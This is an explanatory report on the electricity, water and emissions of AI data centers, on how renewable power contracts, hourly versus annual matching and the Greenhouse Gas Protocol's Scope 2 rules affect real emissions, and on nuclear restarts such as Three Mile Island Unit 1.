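# Clean-power deals, efficiency gains and water pledges, and whether they meet environmental objections without slowing AI

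## What AI data centers consume and what their environmental critics object to

A data center is a building full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Data centers have existed for decades, and they handle web pages, video calls and card payments as well as artificial intelligence (AI). But the AI boom has made them much larger, and environmental groups and neighbors now object to the electricity, water and land they use. AI companies have responded with contracts for renewable power, deals to reopen closed nuclear plants, more efficient machines and promises about water. These measures might satisfy the critics without slowing AI, fail to satisfy them, or even speed AI up.

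### Training, use and the units

The boom has favored the largest sites, known in the industry as hyperscale, which hold at least 5,000 servers each. Hyperscale sites made up 48 percent of data center capacity in 2025, up from about 20 percent in 2018, according to *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026). AI servers contain specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once and give off a lot of heat.

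Developers train a model by feeding it large amounts of text or other data and adjusting its internal numbers until its output is good. A large training run takes weeks. The finished model then answers users' requests, which engineers call inference, for as long as people want to use it. Companies publish little about how their electricity divides between training and use, so the split is uncertain. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) cites a breakdown from Facebook's data centers in 2022, with 10 percent for experiments, 20 percent for training and 70 percent for use. UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), the press notice for a United Nations University report, puts use at 80 to 90 percent. Use accounts for most of the electricity in both estimates, but Facebook's figure covers recommendation systems as well as chatbots, and a company developing the most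 advanced models may well devote a larger share to training and research.

A megawatt measures the rate at which a site draws power, and a megawatt-hour is the amount of electricity that one megawatt delivers in an hour. A 100-megawatt data center running at full power all year would use 876,000 megawatt-hours, or 0.876 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours). Rottenberg and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 1,287 megawatt-hours, which such a site could supply in 13 hours. Outsiders know little about how much electricity it took to train its successor, GPT-4. Rottenberg and colleagues cite 7,200 megawatt-hours, while UNRIC gives 50,000 to 70,000.

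Companies usually announce the size of new sites in megawatts or gigawatts (thousands of megawatts), but the sites consume much less power than those amounts. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes that data centers draw, on average, about half of the grid capacity they request.

Some of a data center's electricity goes to cooling and other overhead rather than to its computers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the center's total electricity use divided by the part that reaches the computers. The ideal is 1.0; at 1.5, overhead uses half as much electricity as the computers do. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimates that overhead fell from 40 percent of American data center electricity in 2014 to 30 percent in 2023, equivalent to a drop in PUE from about 1.67 to 1.43.

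### How much electricity and water

American data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity, according to Smith and colleagues at the same government laboratory. Their central forecast for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8 percent, within a range of 521 to 843. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that data centers worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and expects them to use about 950 in 2030. The 2025 figure is about 1.7 percent of the world's electricity use that year, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts at 28,600 terawatt-hours.

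The two forecasts for 2030 are hard to reconcile, since together they would give the United States more than two-thirds of the world total. Smith and colleagues note that the IEA's 2025 forecast for the United States was only about 430 terawatt-hours, and they attribute the gap to different assumptions about how many servers and chips manufacturers will ship. Both numbers are informed guesses at best.

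The United Nations University estimates that AI accounted for only a fifth of data center electricity in 2025, according to Zawya, a business news site. But the IEA found that consumption at AI-focused sites rose 50 percent that year, compared with 17 percent for all data centers. Demand is also concentrated in certain regions. Cooley and Shimabuku report that data centers used nearly 26 percent of Virginia's electricity in 2023, and UNRIC puts their share in Ireland at 21 percent.

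Estimates of data centers' water use depend on what is counted. Withdrawal is all the water a site takes in, while consumption is the part that evaporates or otherwise does not return to the source. Data centers consume water directly, mostly for cooling, and indirectly, through the power plants that supply them. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that U.S. data centers consumed 66 billion liters (about 17 billion gallons) directly in 2023 and nearly 800 billion liters indirectly.

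The indirect figure is less certain than the direct one. Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) describes a Harvard analysis of 472 large American sites, in which electricity generation accounts for roughly three-quarters of the water. Indirect use is therefore about three times direct use, compared with twelve times in the Berkeley estimate. World totals differ even more. Rottenberg and colleagues cite an IEA estimate of 560 billion liters consumed in 2023, which is less than the Berkeley total for the United States alone. Zawya reports a United Nations University figure of 4.5 trillion liters for 2025. Part of the spread probably comes from evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, which the Berkeley method attributes to electricity users.

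ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, concludes that power plants are the real water problem and that new cooling systems can nearly eliminate water use on site. Cooley and Shimabuku, of the Pacific Institute, a water research group, accept that indirect use is larger and that data centers take a small share of national water, but they worry about the town that supplies the site. The median of 65 facilities, which they take to be large, withdrew 121,000 gallons a day, compared with 18,000 for a large office building. The typical site consumed 74 percent of what it withdrew, while customers of public water systems consume about 12 percent on average. Demand on the hottest days can be 3 to 30 times the average, and the town must size its pipes and treatment works for those days, however small the data centers' share of national water.

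### What the critics object to

The climate objection is that much of data centers' electricity comes from fossil fuels. Rottenberg and colleagues, drawing on the IEA, expect gas and coal to provide about half of it in the near term. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that powering American data centers emitted 61 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2023. The lab assumed the average power mix of each regional grid and left out the companies' own power contracts because it lacked data on them.

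Some developers now build gas plants on their own sites instead of waiting for a grid connection. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants may power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Critics object to these plants on local as well as global grounds, because burning gas releases nitrogen oxides near people's homes. Voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers in June 2026, citing air quality, drinking water and public health, according to *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, an article by Teirstein and Yoder in the environmental news outlet Grist.

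Noise and land use matter more as the industry moves into the countryside. Cooley and Shimabuku report that cities hold 87 percent of existing American data centers, but developers plan to put more than two-thirds of new ones in rural areas. In Box Elder County, Utah, residents are fighting a 40,000-acre project near the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Environmental organizations have responded to such complaints with demands that range from disclosure and cleaner power to a moratorium on construction.

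These worries are common, though far from universal. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026) reports a survey of 8,512 American adults in January 2026. In it, 39 percent said data centers are mostly bad for the environment and 4 percent said they are mostly good. The split was 38 to 6 on home energy costs and 30 to 6 on the quality of life of people nearby. Opinion on local jobs was more favorable, with 25 percent saying the effect is mostly good and 15 percent mostly bad. A quarter of respondents had heard nothing about data centers.

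Half of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans thought data centers were bad for the environment, as did 54 percent of adults under 30 and 26 percent of those 65 and older. The share was 63 percent among people who had heard a lot about data centers and 48 percent among those who had heard a little. People who already dislike data centers may follow the subject more closely, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that opposition will grow as the news spreads. People who had heard a lot were also slightly more likely to complain about energy costs (67 percent) than about the environment.

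Pew Research Center asked about harms but not about remedies, on which critics differ. Some objections are conditional and end once a company meets stated terms, such as using clean power or limiting water use. Others are to AI itself, such as the existential fears that Teirstein and Yoder found among the motives of local opponents, and a cleaner data center does not resolve them.

### Emissions as a product of three numbers

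For greenhouse gases, one identity shows what each company measure can and cannot do:

emissions = amount of computation × energy per computation × emissions per unit of energy

Suppose a company performs 100 units of computation at 1 kilowatt-hour each, on a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. It emits 100 × 1 × 0.4 = 40 kilograms. Some years later it performs 300 units, but better chips have halved the energy per unit and cleaner power has halved the emissions per kilowatt-hour. It now emits 300 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 30 kilograms, a quarter less than before, despite tripling its computation. But its electricity use has risen from 100 to 150 kilowatt-hours, so these improvements don't answer critics who object to the power lines or the bills. If computation had grown fivefold with the same improvements, emissions would have risen to 50 kilograms.

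Researchers use a more detailed version to estimate the emissions of real training runs. They multiply GPU hours by the power each GPU draws, the data center's PUE and the carbon intensity of the grid, as Rottenberg and colleagues explain. GPT-3 and BLOOM, an openly available model from 2022, make a good comparison because they are almost the same size. Training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours at 429 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, which comes to 552 tonnes. Training BLOOM used about 520 megawatt-hours, including overhead, at 57 grams, which comes to about 30 tonnes. BLOOM used well under half the electricity, but its cleaner grid accounts for most of the difference in emissions.

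The same arithmetic applies to whole industries. American data centers used about 60 terawatt-hours a year from 2014 to 2016, even though their services grew substantially, because energy per computation fell about as fast as computation rose. Then AI servers spread, and computation grew faster than efficiency improved. By 2023, consumption had roughly tripled, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The arithmetic doesn't explain why computation grew. Efficiency may be one of the causes, through what economists call the rebound effect.

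The United Nations University estimates data centers' emissions at 189 million tonnes in 2025 and 399 million in 2030, as their electricity use rises from 448 to 945 terawatt-hours. That works out to 0.42 kilograms per kilowatt-hour in both years, so the forecast makes no allowance for cleaner power.

Renewable contracts, nuclear restarts and upgrades of running reactors all aim to cut emissions per unit of energy. Better chips, leaner software and a lower PUE reduce energy per computation. Water pledges target neither, and some of them increase energy use. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) points out that air-cooled chillers use no water but more electricity than evaporative cooling. In *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026) warn that low-carbon electricity does not necessarily use little water or land. In their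 most extreme example, switching from coal to bioenergy on average cuts carbon by 70 percent but multiplies water use more than thirtyfold.

Slowing AI, meaning making the most capable models improve less quickly, concerns only some of the computation that data centers do. Computation matters to capability because training takes more of it as models and their training data grow, and developers have increased both. Rottenberg and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 was trained on about 450 gigabytes of text in 2020, and Meta's Llama 3 on about 15 terabytes in 2024. Research also takes computation, since developers try many designs at small scale before they commit to a large run. Some of those trials yield better algorithms, which get more capability from the same computation, so models can keep improving for a time even if the amount of computation stops growing.

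Running AI for users mostly does not improve the next model. If every developer halved its training and experiments, AI's electricity use would fall by about 15 percent based on Facebook's old breakdown. Based on the United Nations University's estimate, it would fall by 5 to 10 percent, assuming that all the electricity not used to serve users goes to training. UNRIC lists caps on video resolution and answer length among the university's proposals. These would reduce the electricity used to serve users, which is the larger share, without limiting training.

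## When a renewable power contract actually cuts emissions

Renewable power contracts can lower the last number in the emissions identity, emissions per unit of energy. But a contract only transfers money and legal claims. The data center still draws electricity from whichever power plants are running on its grid at the time. Emissions fall if the money leads someone to generate clean electricity that would not otherwise have existed and that electricity replaces power from fossil fuels.

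### From contract to certificate to "100 percent renewable"

A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a long-term contract to buy a power plant's output. A developer who wants to build a solar farm usually has to borrow much of the cost, and lenders want evidence that the farm will earn enough to repay them. A company supplies that evidence, often before construction starts, by agreeing to buy the output at a fixed price for, say, 15 years.

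Many of these deals are virtual PPAs, in which the company never receives the electricity. Suppose the two sides agree on $40 per megawatt-hour. The developer sells the farm's power on the local market. When the market price is $30, the company pays the developer the missing $10, and when it is $55, the developer pays the company the extra $15. The developer earns $40 either way. The company still buys electricity for its data centers from the local utility.

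The company receives renewable energy certificates, each a tradable record of one megawatt-hour of renewable generation. A plant's owner can sell certificates separately from the electricity, or "unbundled", and buyers can resell them many times before somebody retires them and claims the environmental benefit (Riepin and Brown, 2024, *On the means, costs, and system-level impacts of 24/7 carbon-free energy procurement*). A wind farm that has been running for 15 years earns certificates just as a new one does. Earlier studies of this market concluded that unbundled purchases lead to little or no extra clean generation, according to a review in *System-level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-free Electricity Procurement Strategies*, a 2023 working paper by Xu, Ricks and colleagues from Princeton's ZERO Lab.

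Thousands of companies report emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of voluntary standards that some governments now build into law. Its 2015 rules for purchased electricity, known as Scope 2, require companies to calculate their emissions in two ways (GHG Protocol, *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary*, 2026). The location-based method multiplies a company's electricity use by the average emissions rate of the grids where it operates. The market-based method is based on the company's contracts, so a megawatt-hour with a renewable certificate counts as zero emissions. A company with enough certificates can therefore report 100 percent renewable electricity and almost no market-based emissions even if gas plants supply its data centers every night.

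### Matching, delivery and additionality

A company that says it runs on 100 percent renewable electricity usually means that it bought as much clean electricity over the year as it used, regardless of the hour or place of generation. This is called annual matching. Hourly matching is stricter because it covers each hour's use with clean electricity generated in that hour on the same grid. Same-grid generation can also be required without hourly matching. Additionality means that a purchase brings about clean generation that would not otherwise have existed.

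A purchase can have some of these properties and lack the rest, as in these examples for a company with a data center in Virginia:

| Purchase | Covers the year's use | Covers every hour's use | Same grid | Additional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates from an old wind farm in Texas | Yes | No | No | No |
| A contract that gets a large solar farm built in Virginia | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Round-the-clock power from a nearby nuclear plant that would have run anyway | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
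| A contract that gets a small wind farm built in India | No | No | No | Yes |

This independence has one exception. A company that covers every hour of its electricity use with clean power from its own grid also covers the whole year, but it may not have added any clean power.

Suppose a data center draws a constant 100 megawatts, and a 400-megawatt solar farm on the same grid runs at full output for six hours a day. The data center uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day and the farm generates the same amount, so the annual match is 100 percent. But the data center can use only 100 of the farm's 400 megawatts during those six hours, which covers 600 of its 2,400 megawatt-hours, an hourly match of 25 percent. It draws the other 1,800 from the grid when the farm is idle, and the farm sends an equal surplus to other customers by day.

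A data center can match 100 percent of its annual electricity use with solar power and still raise emissions, depending on what the solar farm's daytime surplus replaces and whether the farm would have been built without the contract. Suppose gas plants supply the data center whenever the farm is idle, emitting 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, or 720 tonnes a day. If the surplus replaces power from similar gas plants, it avoids 720 tonnes, and the data center adds nothing overall. If half the surplus only replaces other solar power, it avoids 360 tonnes, leaving a net addition of 360. If the farm would have been built anyway, the contract changes nothing. The data center then adds 2,400 megawatt-hours of daily demand, and emissions rise by 960 tonnes a day if gas plants meet all of it.

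A battery could close the gap, but it would have to be huge. Ignoring losses, it would store 1,800 megawatt-hours a day, charging at 300 megawatts in the sunny hours and delivering 100 megawatts for the other 18. Cloudy weeks would require even more storage. Buyers who want hourly matching therefore look for sources that don't depend on the weather, such as geothermal and nuclear plants.

The hourly scores that companies publish can be more generous than the 25 percent in this example. Riepin and Brown use a method that Google published in 2021, which also gives a company credit for clean power already on the grid. Leaving out storage, it comes to this:

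hourly score = (contracted clean electricity used in the hour it is generated + grid electricity × clean share of the grid in that hour) ÷ total electricity use

If a solar farm covers 25 percent of a data center's electricity use and the grid is 40 percent clean while the farm is idle, the data center's clean-power score is 25 + 0.75 × 40 = 55 percent. So a company can raise its score by choosing a cleaner grid, without paying for a new plant.

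### What the grid models find

Nobody can observe which plants developers would have built without a contract, so researchers simulate grids with and without one. Xu and colleagues modeled the western United States using GenX, an open-source model that finds the cheapest set of plants, storage and power lines to meet future demand hour by hour. In their simulations, a share of business customers in California and the Mountain West bought clean power under different rules. All purchases had to come from new plants in the customers' own region, a much tougher condition than most annual claims meet.

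Annual matching still had zero or nearly zero long-run effect on the grid's emissions. The contracted solar and wind farms mostly replaced similar farms that other developers would have built, and fossil generation barely changed. Hourly matching reduced emissions significantly because buyers had to secure clean power even in hours when the market would otherwise have favored gas. It also created demand for long-duration storage and for clean plants that can run at any time, which otherwise had no buyers in the model. The extra cost could exceed $20 per megawatt-hour, or about $17.5 million a year for the 100-megawatt data center above, but it fell when buyers could choose from more technologies.

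A new plant is therefore not necessarily additional, and much depends on the surrounding policy. Many western states require utilities to hold certificates for a share of their sales. ESIG's *System-Level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement Strategies* (2023), which records the researchers' answers to questions from a webinar on the Princeton work, puts that legal demand at about 34 percent of the region's electricity and the qualifying supply at 43 percent. With such a surplus, a company that buys certificates takes only ones that nobody else needed. When Xu and colleagues modeled a binding clean electricity standard, annual matching became the cheapest way to cut emissions further, although the total cut remained modest.

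The researchers said that a large rise in the cost of clean energy could also eliminate the surplus. Costs have since risen. Congress ended the federal tax credits for wind and solar as of July 2026 (Webber, 2026, *Big tech was embracing clean energy and turning a corner*, Associated Press). If developers now build fewer farms without corporate contracts, a contract is more likely to lead to a farm that would not otherwise be built. The 2023 Princeton result may therefore be too pessimistic about contracts signed today, but finding out would require a new model run.

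Riepin and Brown, whose work Google funded, ran a similar comparison for Europe. They assumed that a tenth of business demand in Ireland, western Denmark, Germany or Poland took part, and simulated 2025 and 2030 in three-hour steps. They too required new, local plants. Hourly matching reduced the grid's emissions significantly, even on the cleaner grids of 2030. *System Effects of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement*, by EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, also found that annual matching had more limited effects than hourly matching. But a companion EPRI study, *System Impacts of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement and "Emissionality" Strategies*, found that the effect of hourly matching depends on policy incentives, the region and the available technologies.

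The machines that make hydrogen from water are also large new loads, so research on them provides another test. *Electrolyzers Bidding in Electricity Markets under Green Hydrogen Regulations and Uncertainty* (2025) reviews this work. In one American study, hydrogen made under annual matching always caused more emissions than hydrogen made from natural gas. Another study found that the result for annual matching depends heavily on how the modeler defines additionality, while hourly matching caused lower emissions than the natural gas method in every case. The evidence for hourly matching is therefore stronger than the evidence that annual matching achieves nothing.

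All of these models assume that developers build whatever is cheapest and can always find the money. In practice, a fixed-price contract may persuade a bank to lend. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2025) argued that the limitations of this kind of modeling affect how to interpret the finding that broad classes of voluntary purchases have no impact. Corporate buyers signed for 11 gigawatts of new renewable capacity in 2021, equal to about a third of that year's American additions, according to Xu and colleagues. Some of those projects very likely needed their buyers, though we can't tell from the figure how many did.

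In *Certificates without Electrons*, Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026) call the mismatch between a data center's electricity use and its credited generation the "timing wedge". In the example above, it is 1,800 megawatt-hours a day. To try to measure what happens on real grids, they compared areas near AI developers' data centers with similar areas elsewhere, before and after the release of large language models. Fossil generation near the data centers rose by hundreds of gigawatt-hours, and wholesale prices rose by up to 25 percent in the worst-affected zone of PJM, the grid that serves Virginia and much of the eastern United States. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because companies rarely reveal where and when they train a model. The researchers relied mainly on release dates and had verified training details for only four models.

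The same work uses a theoretical model of buyers and developers to rank types of purchase by how much new renewable capacity they lead to. Unbundled certificates lead to essentially none, and renewable plants with storage at the data center lead to the most.

### The case for counting avoided emissions

Amazon, Meta, Salesforce and General Motors prefer a different measure, which Xu and colleagues call emissions matching. A company estimates the emissions its electricity use causes each hour, based on which plants would raise or lower their output in response to a small change in demand. It then buys enough clean power, on any grid, to avoid the same amount of emissions. If the data center above is on a grid where the responding plants burn gas and emit 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, it causes 960 tonnes of emissions a day. A wind farm on a coal-heavy grid that avoids 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour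 could offset that with 1,200 megawatt-hours, half of what annual matching requires.

This approach appeals because it directs money to where it cuts the most carbon. An hourly rule can lead a company to spend heavily on clean power for the last few nighttime hours in California, when the same sum might replace far more coal power in another state or country. In Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*, Gavin McCormick of WattTime, a nonprofit that promotes this approach, says the choice between strict rules with more impact and loose ones with less leaves out options that are "cheap but more impactful".

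Xu and colleagues also tested emissions matching and found a near-zero long-run effect. The usual calculation treats the set of power plants as fixed, so it doesn't count a solar farm that another developer cancels because the new one has taken its market. But to keep the comparison simple, they allowed customers to buy power only within their own region. This excluded the distant, coal-heavy grids that the case for emissions matching mostly depends on. Their result is therefore a good reason to distrust the standard calculation of avoided emissions, but a weaker reason to reject buying clean power far away.

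Opponents of an hourly rule also worry that companies will stop buying clean power. According to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026), 87 percent of respondents who opposed a mandatory rule feared that it would discourage participation in clean energy markets, 86 percent objected to the administrative burden, and 71 percent doubted that it would make emissions figures much more accurate. A few predicted that buyers would switch from long contracts to unbundled certificates, the purchase with the least effect. Losing some annual matching would matter little for the climate if it achieves almost nothing, as in the Princeton model, but the loss could be serious if contracts help developers borrow.

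### Where the Greenhouse Gas Protocol revision stands

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol began revising its Scope 2 rules in 2022. In July 2025 its standards board approved, for public consultation, a proposal that would require large organizations to match their electricity use hour by hour with clean power that could plausibly reach them. Organizations below a size threshold could keep annual matching. According to GHG Protocol's *Summary of ISB Meeting* (2026), the board declined to put forward a separate proposal for regular reporting of marginal emissions, which are needed for emissions matching, and passed it to another working group.

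The proposal did not require additionality, so a data center company could comply by buying the output of dams and reactors that already run. The main models do not cover this case because they allow only new plants. A few respondents raised this objection, but most of the resistance came from respondents who thought the proposal was too strict. Trellis reports that only 22 percent of respondents, and 12 percent of businesses, strongly favored the hourly rule. The results reflect who would bear the cost more than the effect on the climate, since companies, industry groups and consultants sent in 62 percent of the nearly 1,100 responses. Nonprofits and academics were split about evenly.

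The GHG Protocol's board changed course in July 2026. *Independent Standard Board* (2026), the minutes, describes two theories of how corporate purchases help. One is that purchases cut emissions when rules tie them to new plants, the right hours and the right grid. The other is that loose rules help more because they draw more buyers and money into the market. In an informal poll, a supermajority of the board backed developing two separate market-based measures, each allowing different claims. The board left open whether companies would have to report both, either or only the stricter one.

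A technical working group was due to take up the details in September. GHG Protocol (2025) originally planned to release revised text by mid-2026 and a final standard by the end of 2027. But the next public consultation is now unlikely before the second quarter of 2027, according to Nellissery and Todea (2026), who follow the process for Canadian buyers of renewable power. The 2015 rules still apply until then, so a company may still use annual matching to calculate its market-based figure.

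The Science Based Targets initiative, which certifies corporate climate goals, has made hourly matching optional for now. But it will require major electricity users to disclose how closely their clean power matches their consumption each hour, according to Wright (2026), in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*. Google is expanding its use of certificates that record the hour of generation. Stauffer (2026), in *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*, presents this as a way to support a cleaner and more reliable grid.

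### Microsoft's tenfold rise

Microsoft's market-based emissions from purchased electricity rose 945 percent in one year. The figures below come from Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* and cover fiscal years, the latest of which ended on June 30, 2025.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use (terawatt-hours) | 29.8 | 37.0 | +24% |
| Location-based emissions (million tonnes) | 9.96 | 12.03 | +21% |
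| Market-based emissions (million tonnes) | 0.26 | 2.71 | +945% |
| Market-based emissions in Asia (million tonnes) | 0.23 | 2.05 | +781% |
| Market-based emissions in North America (tonnes) | 1,325 | 1,232 | −7% |

The main cause was that Microsoft stopped buying unbundled, short-term certificates from existing projects in February 2025 and left them out of its figures for the whole fiscal year. The company did not say how much of the rise came from this change and how much from growth, according to ESG Today's *Microsoft’s Carbon Footprint Jumps 25% as AI Buildout Challenges Climate Goals*. As a rough estimate, market-based emissions would have risen by about 62,000 tonnes if they had grown only as fast as electricity use. They rose by 2.45 million tonnes, so nearly all of the jump reflects certificates that Microsoft no longer buys.

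Giving up those certificates raised Microsoft's market-based total without making any grid dirtier. The certificates had removed emissions from that total, while the location-based figure had included them all along. Melanie Nakagawa, Microsoft's chief sustainability officer, told Axios in *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* that the decision raises reported emissions in the near term but helps to expand carbon-free capacity. Research on unbundled certificates supports the first half of that reasoning, that the old purchases did little. Whether the new ones do more depends on which projects needed Microsoft's money, and the fact sheet doesn't show which did.

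Microsoft's electricity use in North America caused 6.3 million tonnes of emissions when calculated from grid averages, but 1,232 tonnes, about one five-thousandth as much, under the market-based method. Asia accounts for roughly three-quarters of the reported increase, so the headline figure barely reflects the growth of Microsoft's American data centers.

Microsoft still says it matched 100 percent of its annual electricity use with renewable energy. Its long-term contracts and other purchases covered 34.5 of 37.0 terawatt-hours, or 93 percent. The fact sheet reaches 100 percent by adding the renewable share of the ordinary grid mix, which every customer on those grids receives. By the same measure, which excludes short-term certificates, the company was at 78 percent a year earlier. That implies its contracted and grid renewables grew by nearly 14 terawatt-hours, about twice the growth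 in its electricity use. This is a considerable expansion, even if some of the plants would have been built without the contracts.

Power contracts also don't cover a growing part of the footprint. Emissions from capital goods, mainly servers and other long-lived equipment, rose 44 percent to 9.0 million tonnes, more than three times the market-based emissions from electricity.

The fiscal year ended before Microsoft's largest gas projects became public. Stand.earth's *Microsoft’s faltering commitment to decarbonization goals prompts criticism in open letter* (2026), from an environmental campaign group, lists three of them:

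- a 2.5-gigawatt plant near Pecos, Texas, that Chevron and the investment firm Engine No. 1 would develop, with room to grow to 5 gigawatts
- 900 megawatts at a site that Microsoft is leasing in Abilene, Texas
- 1.35 gigawatts in Mason County, West Virginia

Stand.earth estimates that the three sites could emit 15.5 million tonnes a year, more than the location-based total for all of Microsoft's electricity in fiscal 2025. That figure is best read as an upper limit, because it corresponds to all three sites running at full power around the clock. At half that output, they would still emit nearly 8 million tonnes.

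Asked about the gas projects, Nakagawa told Axios that Microsoft balances its climate goals against reliability and the need to bring power online quickly, and that it already has several gigawatts of carbon-free electricity in Texas. Microsoft can count those contracts toward an annual matching target while running a gas-powered data center, but they cannot help meet an hourly target at a site with its own gas plant and no grid connection, because no solar or wind power can reach the site.

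Microsoft had promised hourly matching through its "100/100/0" goal, which was to cover 100 percent of its electricity, 100 percent of the time, with zero-carbon purchases by 2030. In spring 2026, news outlets reported that the company was discussing whether to abandon the goal, and in May more than 50 organizations signed a letter urging it not to. According to Stand.earth, Microsoft replied that it remains committed to "100% matched" clean energy, which is the annual standard. The fact sheet that followed contains no hourly score. As far as is publicly known, Microsoft has neither formally dropped the goal nor recommitted to it. The goal is separate from the company's better-known pledge to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030. Nakagawa declined to confirm directly that Microsoft is on track to meet that pledge.

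### Google, Amazon and Meta

According to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026), the other large buyers reached 100 percent annual matching earlier, Google in 2017, Meta in 2020 and Amazon in 2023. Webber reports that total emissions still rose over roughly the first five years of the companies' climate pledges, by more than 60 percent at Meta, nearly 50 percent at Google, 33 percent at Amazon and more than 23 percent at Microsoft. These totals include construction and equipment, so they don't measure how well the power contracts worked.

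In the 2026 disclosures, Amazon again matched its global electricity use with clean power while its emissions rose, according to *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power* (Holder, 2026). Axios describes similar increases at Google.

The companies differ more in what they aim for beyond the annual match. Google set an hourly matching goal for 2030 and reported reaching 66 percent in 2024, after seven years of full annual matching. It now calls its 2030 climate goals a "moonshot". Amazon and Meta have instead backed the avoided-emissions approach, which doesn't set an hourly target.

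Google, Meta and Microsoft all plan to use gas power. Three new gas plants will supply a Meta data center in rural Louisiana, and two will help power a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, while both companies invest in solar power elsewhere, Webber reports. Google plans to buy power from a gas plant in Decatur, Illinois, whose operator would capture the carbon dioxide and store it underground. If the capture works as intended, that plant will emit much less than the others. Investors need about 30 years to recover the cost of a gas plant, so the plants in Louisiana and Wisconsin could well keep burning gas after the accompanying solar contracts expire.

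## Nuclear restarts, upgrades and purchases from running plants

A nuclear reactor runs day and night, so a data center that buys from a nearby one can match close to 100 percent of its electricity use hour by hour. But most of the nuclear capacity that technology companies have contracted was already running, and a contract cuts emissions only if the plant produces more than it would have without the contract.

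Suppose a grid has a steady demand of 10,000 megawatts, which nuclear plants (4,000 megawatts) and gas plants (6,000 megawatts) supply. A data center that draws 1,000 megawatts joins the grid and signs a nuclear contract of the same size. If the data center would have come anyway and gas plants fill every gap, the result depends on where the nuclear power comes from:

| Source of the 1,000 megawatts | Gas power without the contract | Gas power with the contract | Gas power avoided |
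|---|---|---|---|
| A closed plant that reopens | 7,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| A running plant, with 250 megawatts from an uprate | 7,000 | 6,750 | 250 |
| A running plant that would otherwise close | 8,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| A running plant that would stay open anyway | 7,000 | 7,000 | 0 |
| A new reactor | 7,000 | 7,000 until it opens, then 6,000 | 0, then 1,000 |

An uprate is an equipment upgrade that lets a running plant produce more power. Saving a plant from closure avoids as much gas power as reopening one, but the grid's gas power still rises from 6,000 to 7,000 megawatts when the data center arrives. Buying from a plant that would have stayed open anyway adds 1,000 megawatts of gas power if the data center would not have been built without the contract.

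### Reopening Three Mile Island Unit 1

Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had two reactors. Unit 2 partly melted down in 1979 and never ran again. Unit 1 was down for refueling at the time and stayed offline until October 1985. It then ran until September 2019, when its owner closed it for economic reasons, although the machinery worked well. In its last year, Unit 1 produced 96.3 percent of what it would have produced at full power all year, a measure known as its capacity factor.

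Exactly five years after the closure, Constellation, the power company that owns the reactor, announced that Microsoft would buy the plant's output for 20 years. Constellation renamed the 835-megawatt plant the Crane Clean Energy Center and began restoring the turbine, generator, main transformer, and cooling and control systems. The work costs about $1.6 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's *Nuclear Momentum Meets the Megawatt Test*. Microsoft gets all of the electricity and the right to claim it as clean, and its steady payments justify the expense for Constellation. In November 2025, the federal government lent Constellation $1 billion for the project, according to the US Department of Energy's *EDF Project* page.

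Regulators granted several approvals in 2026. In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of grid rights to Crane from Eddystone, a gas plant near Philadelphia. The grid operator counts a plant as dependable supply only up to the grid rights it holds. The transfer could spare Crane from waiting for some new transmission equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, approved a license amendment concerning fuel, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026).

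The NRC finished its environmental review of the Crane restart in September and found no significant impact, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Constellation has asked the NRC for an exemption and three license amendments that would let the reactor run until April 2034, when its old license would have expired. The company intends to seek an extension to 2054. It now plans to restart Crane in the second half of 2027, earlier than the 2028 date it first expected.

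Constellation's nuclear fleet had a capacity factor of 93 percent in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, Crane's yearly output would be:

835 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.93 ≈ 6.8 million megawatt-hours, or 6.8 terawatt-hours

Crane's likely annual output equals 3.5 percent of the 192 terawatt-hours that American data centers used in 2024. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's central forecast is that their use will grow by about 76 terawatt-hours a year until 2030, so Crane would cover roughly one month of that growth. Microsoft's electricity use rose by 7.2 terawatt-hours in fiscal 2025, slightly more than Crane is likely to produce in a year.

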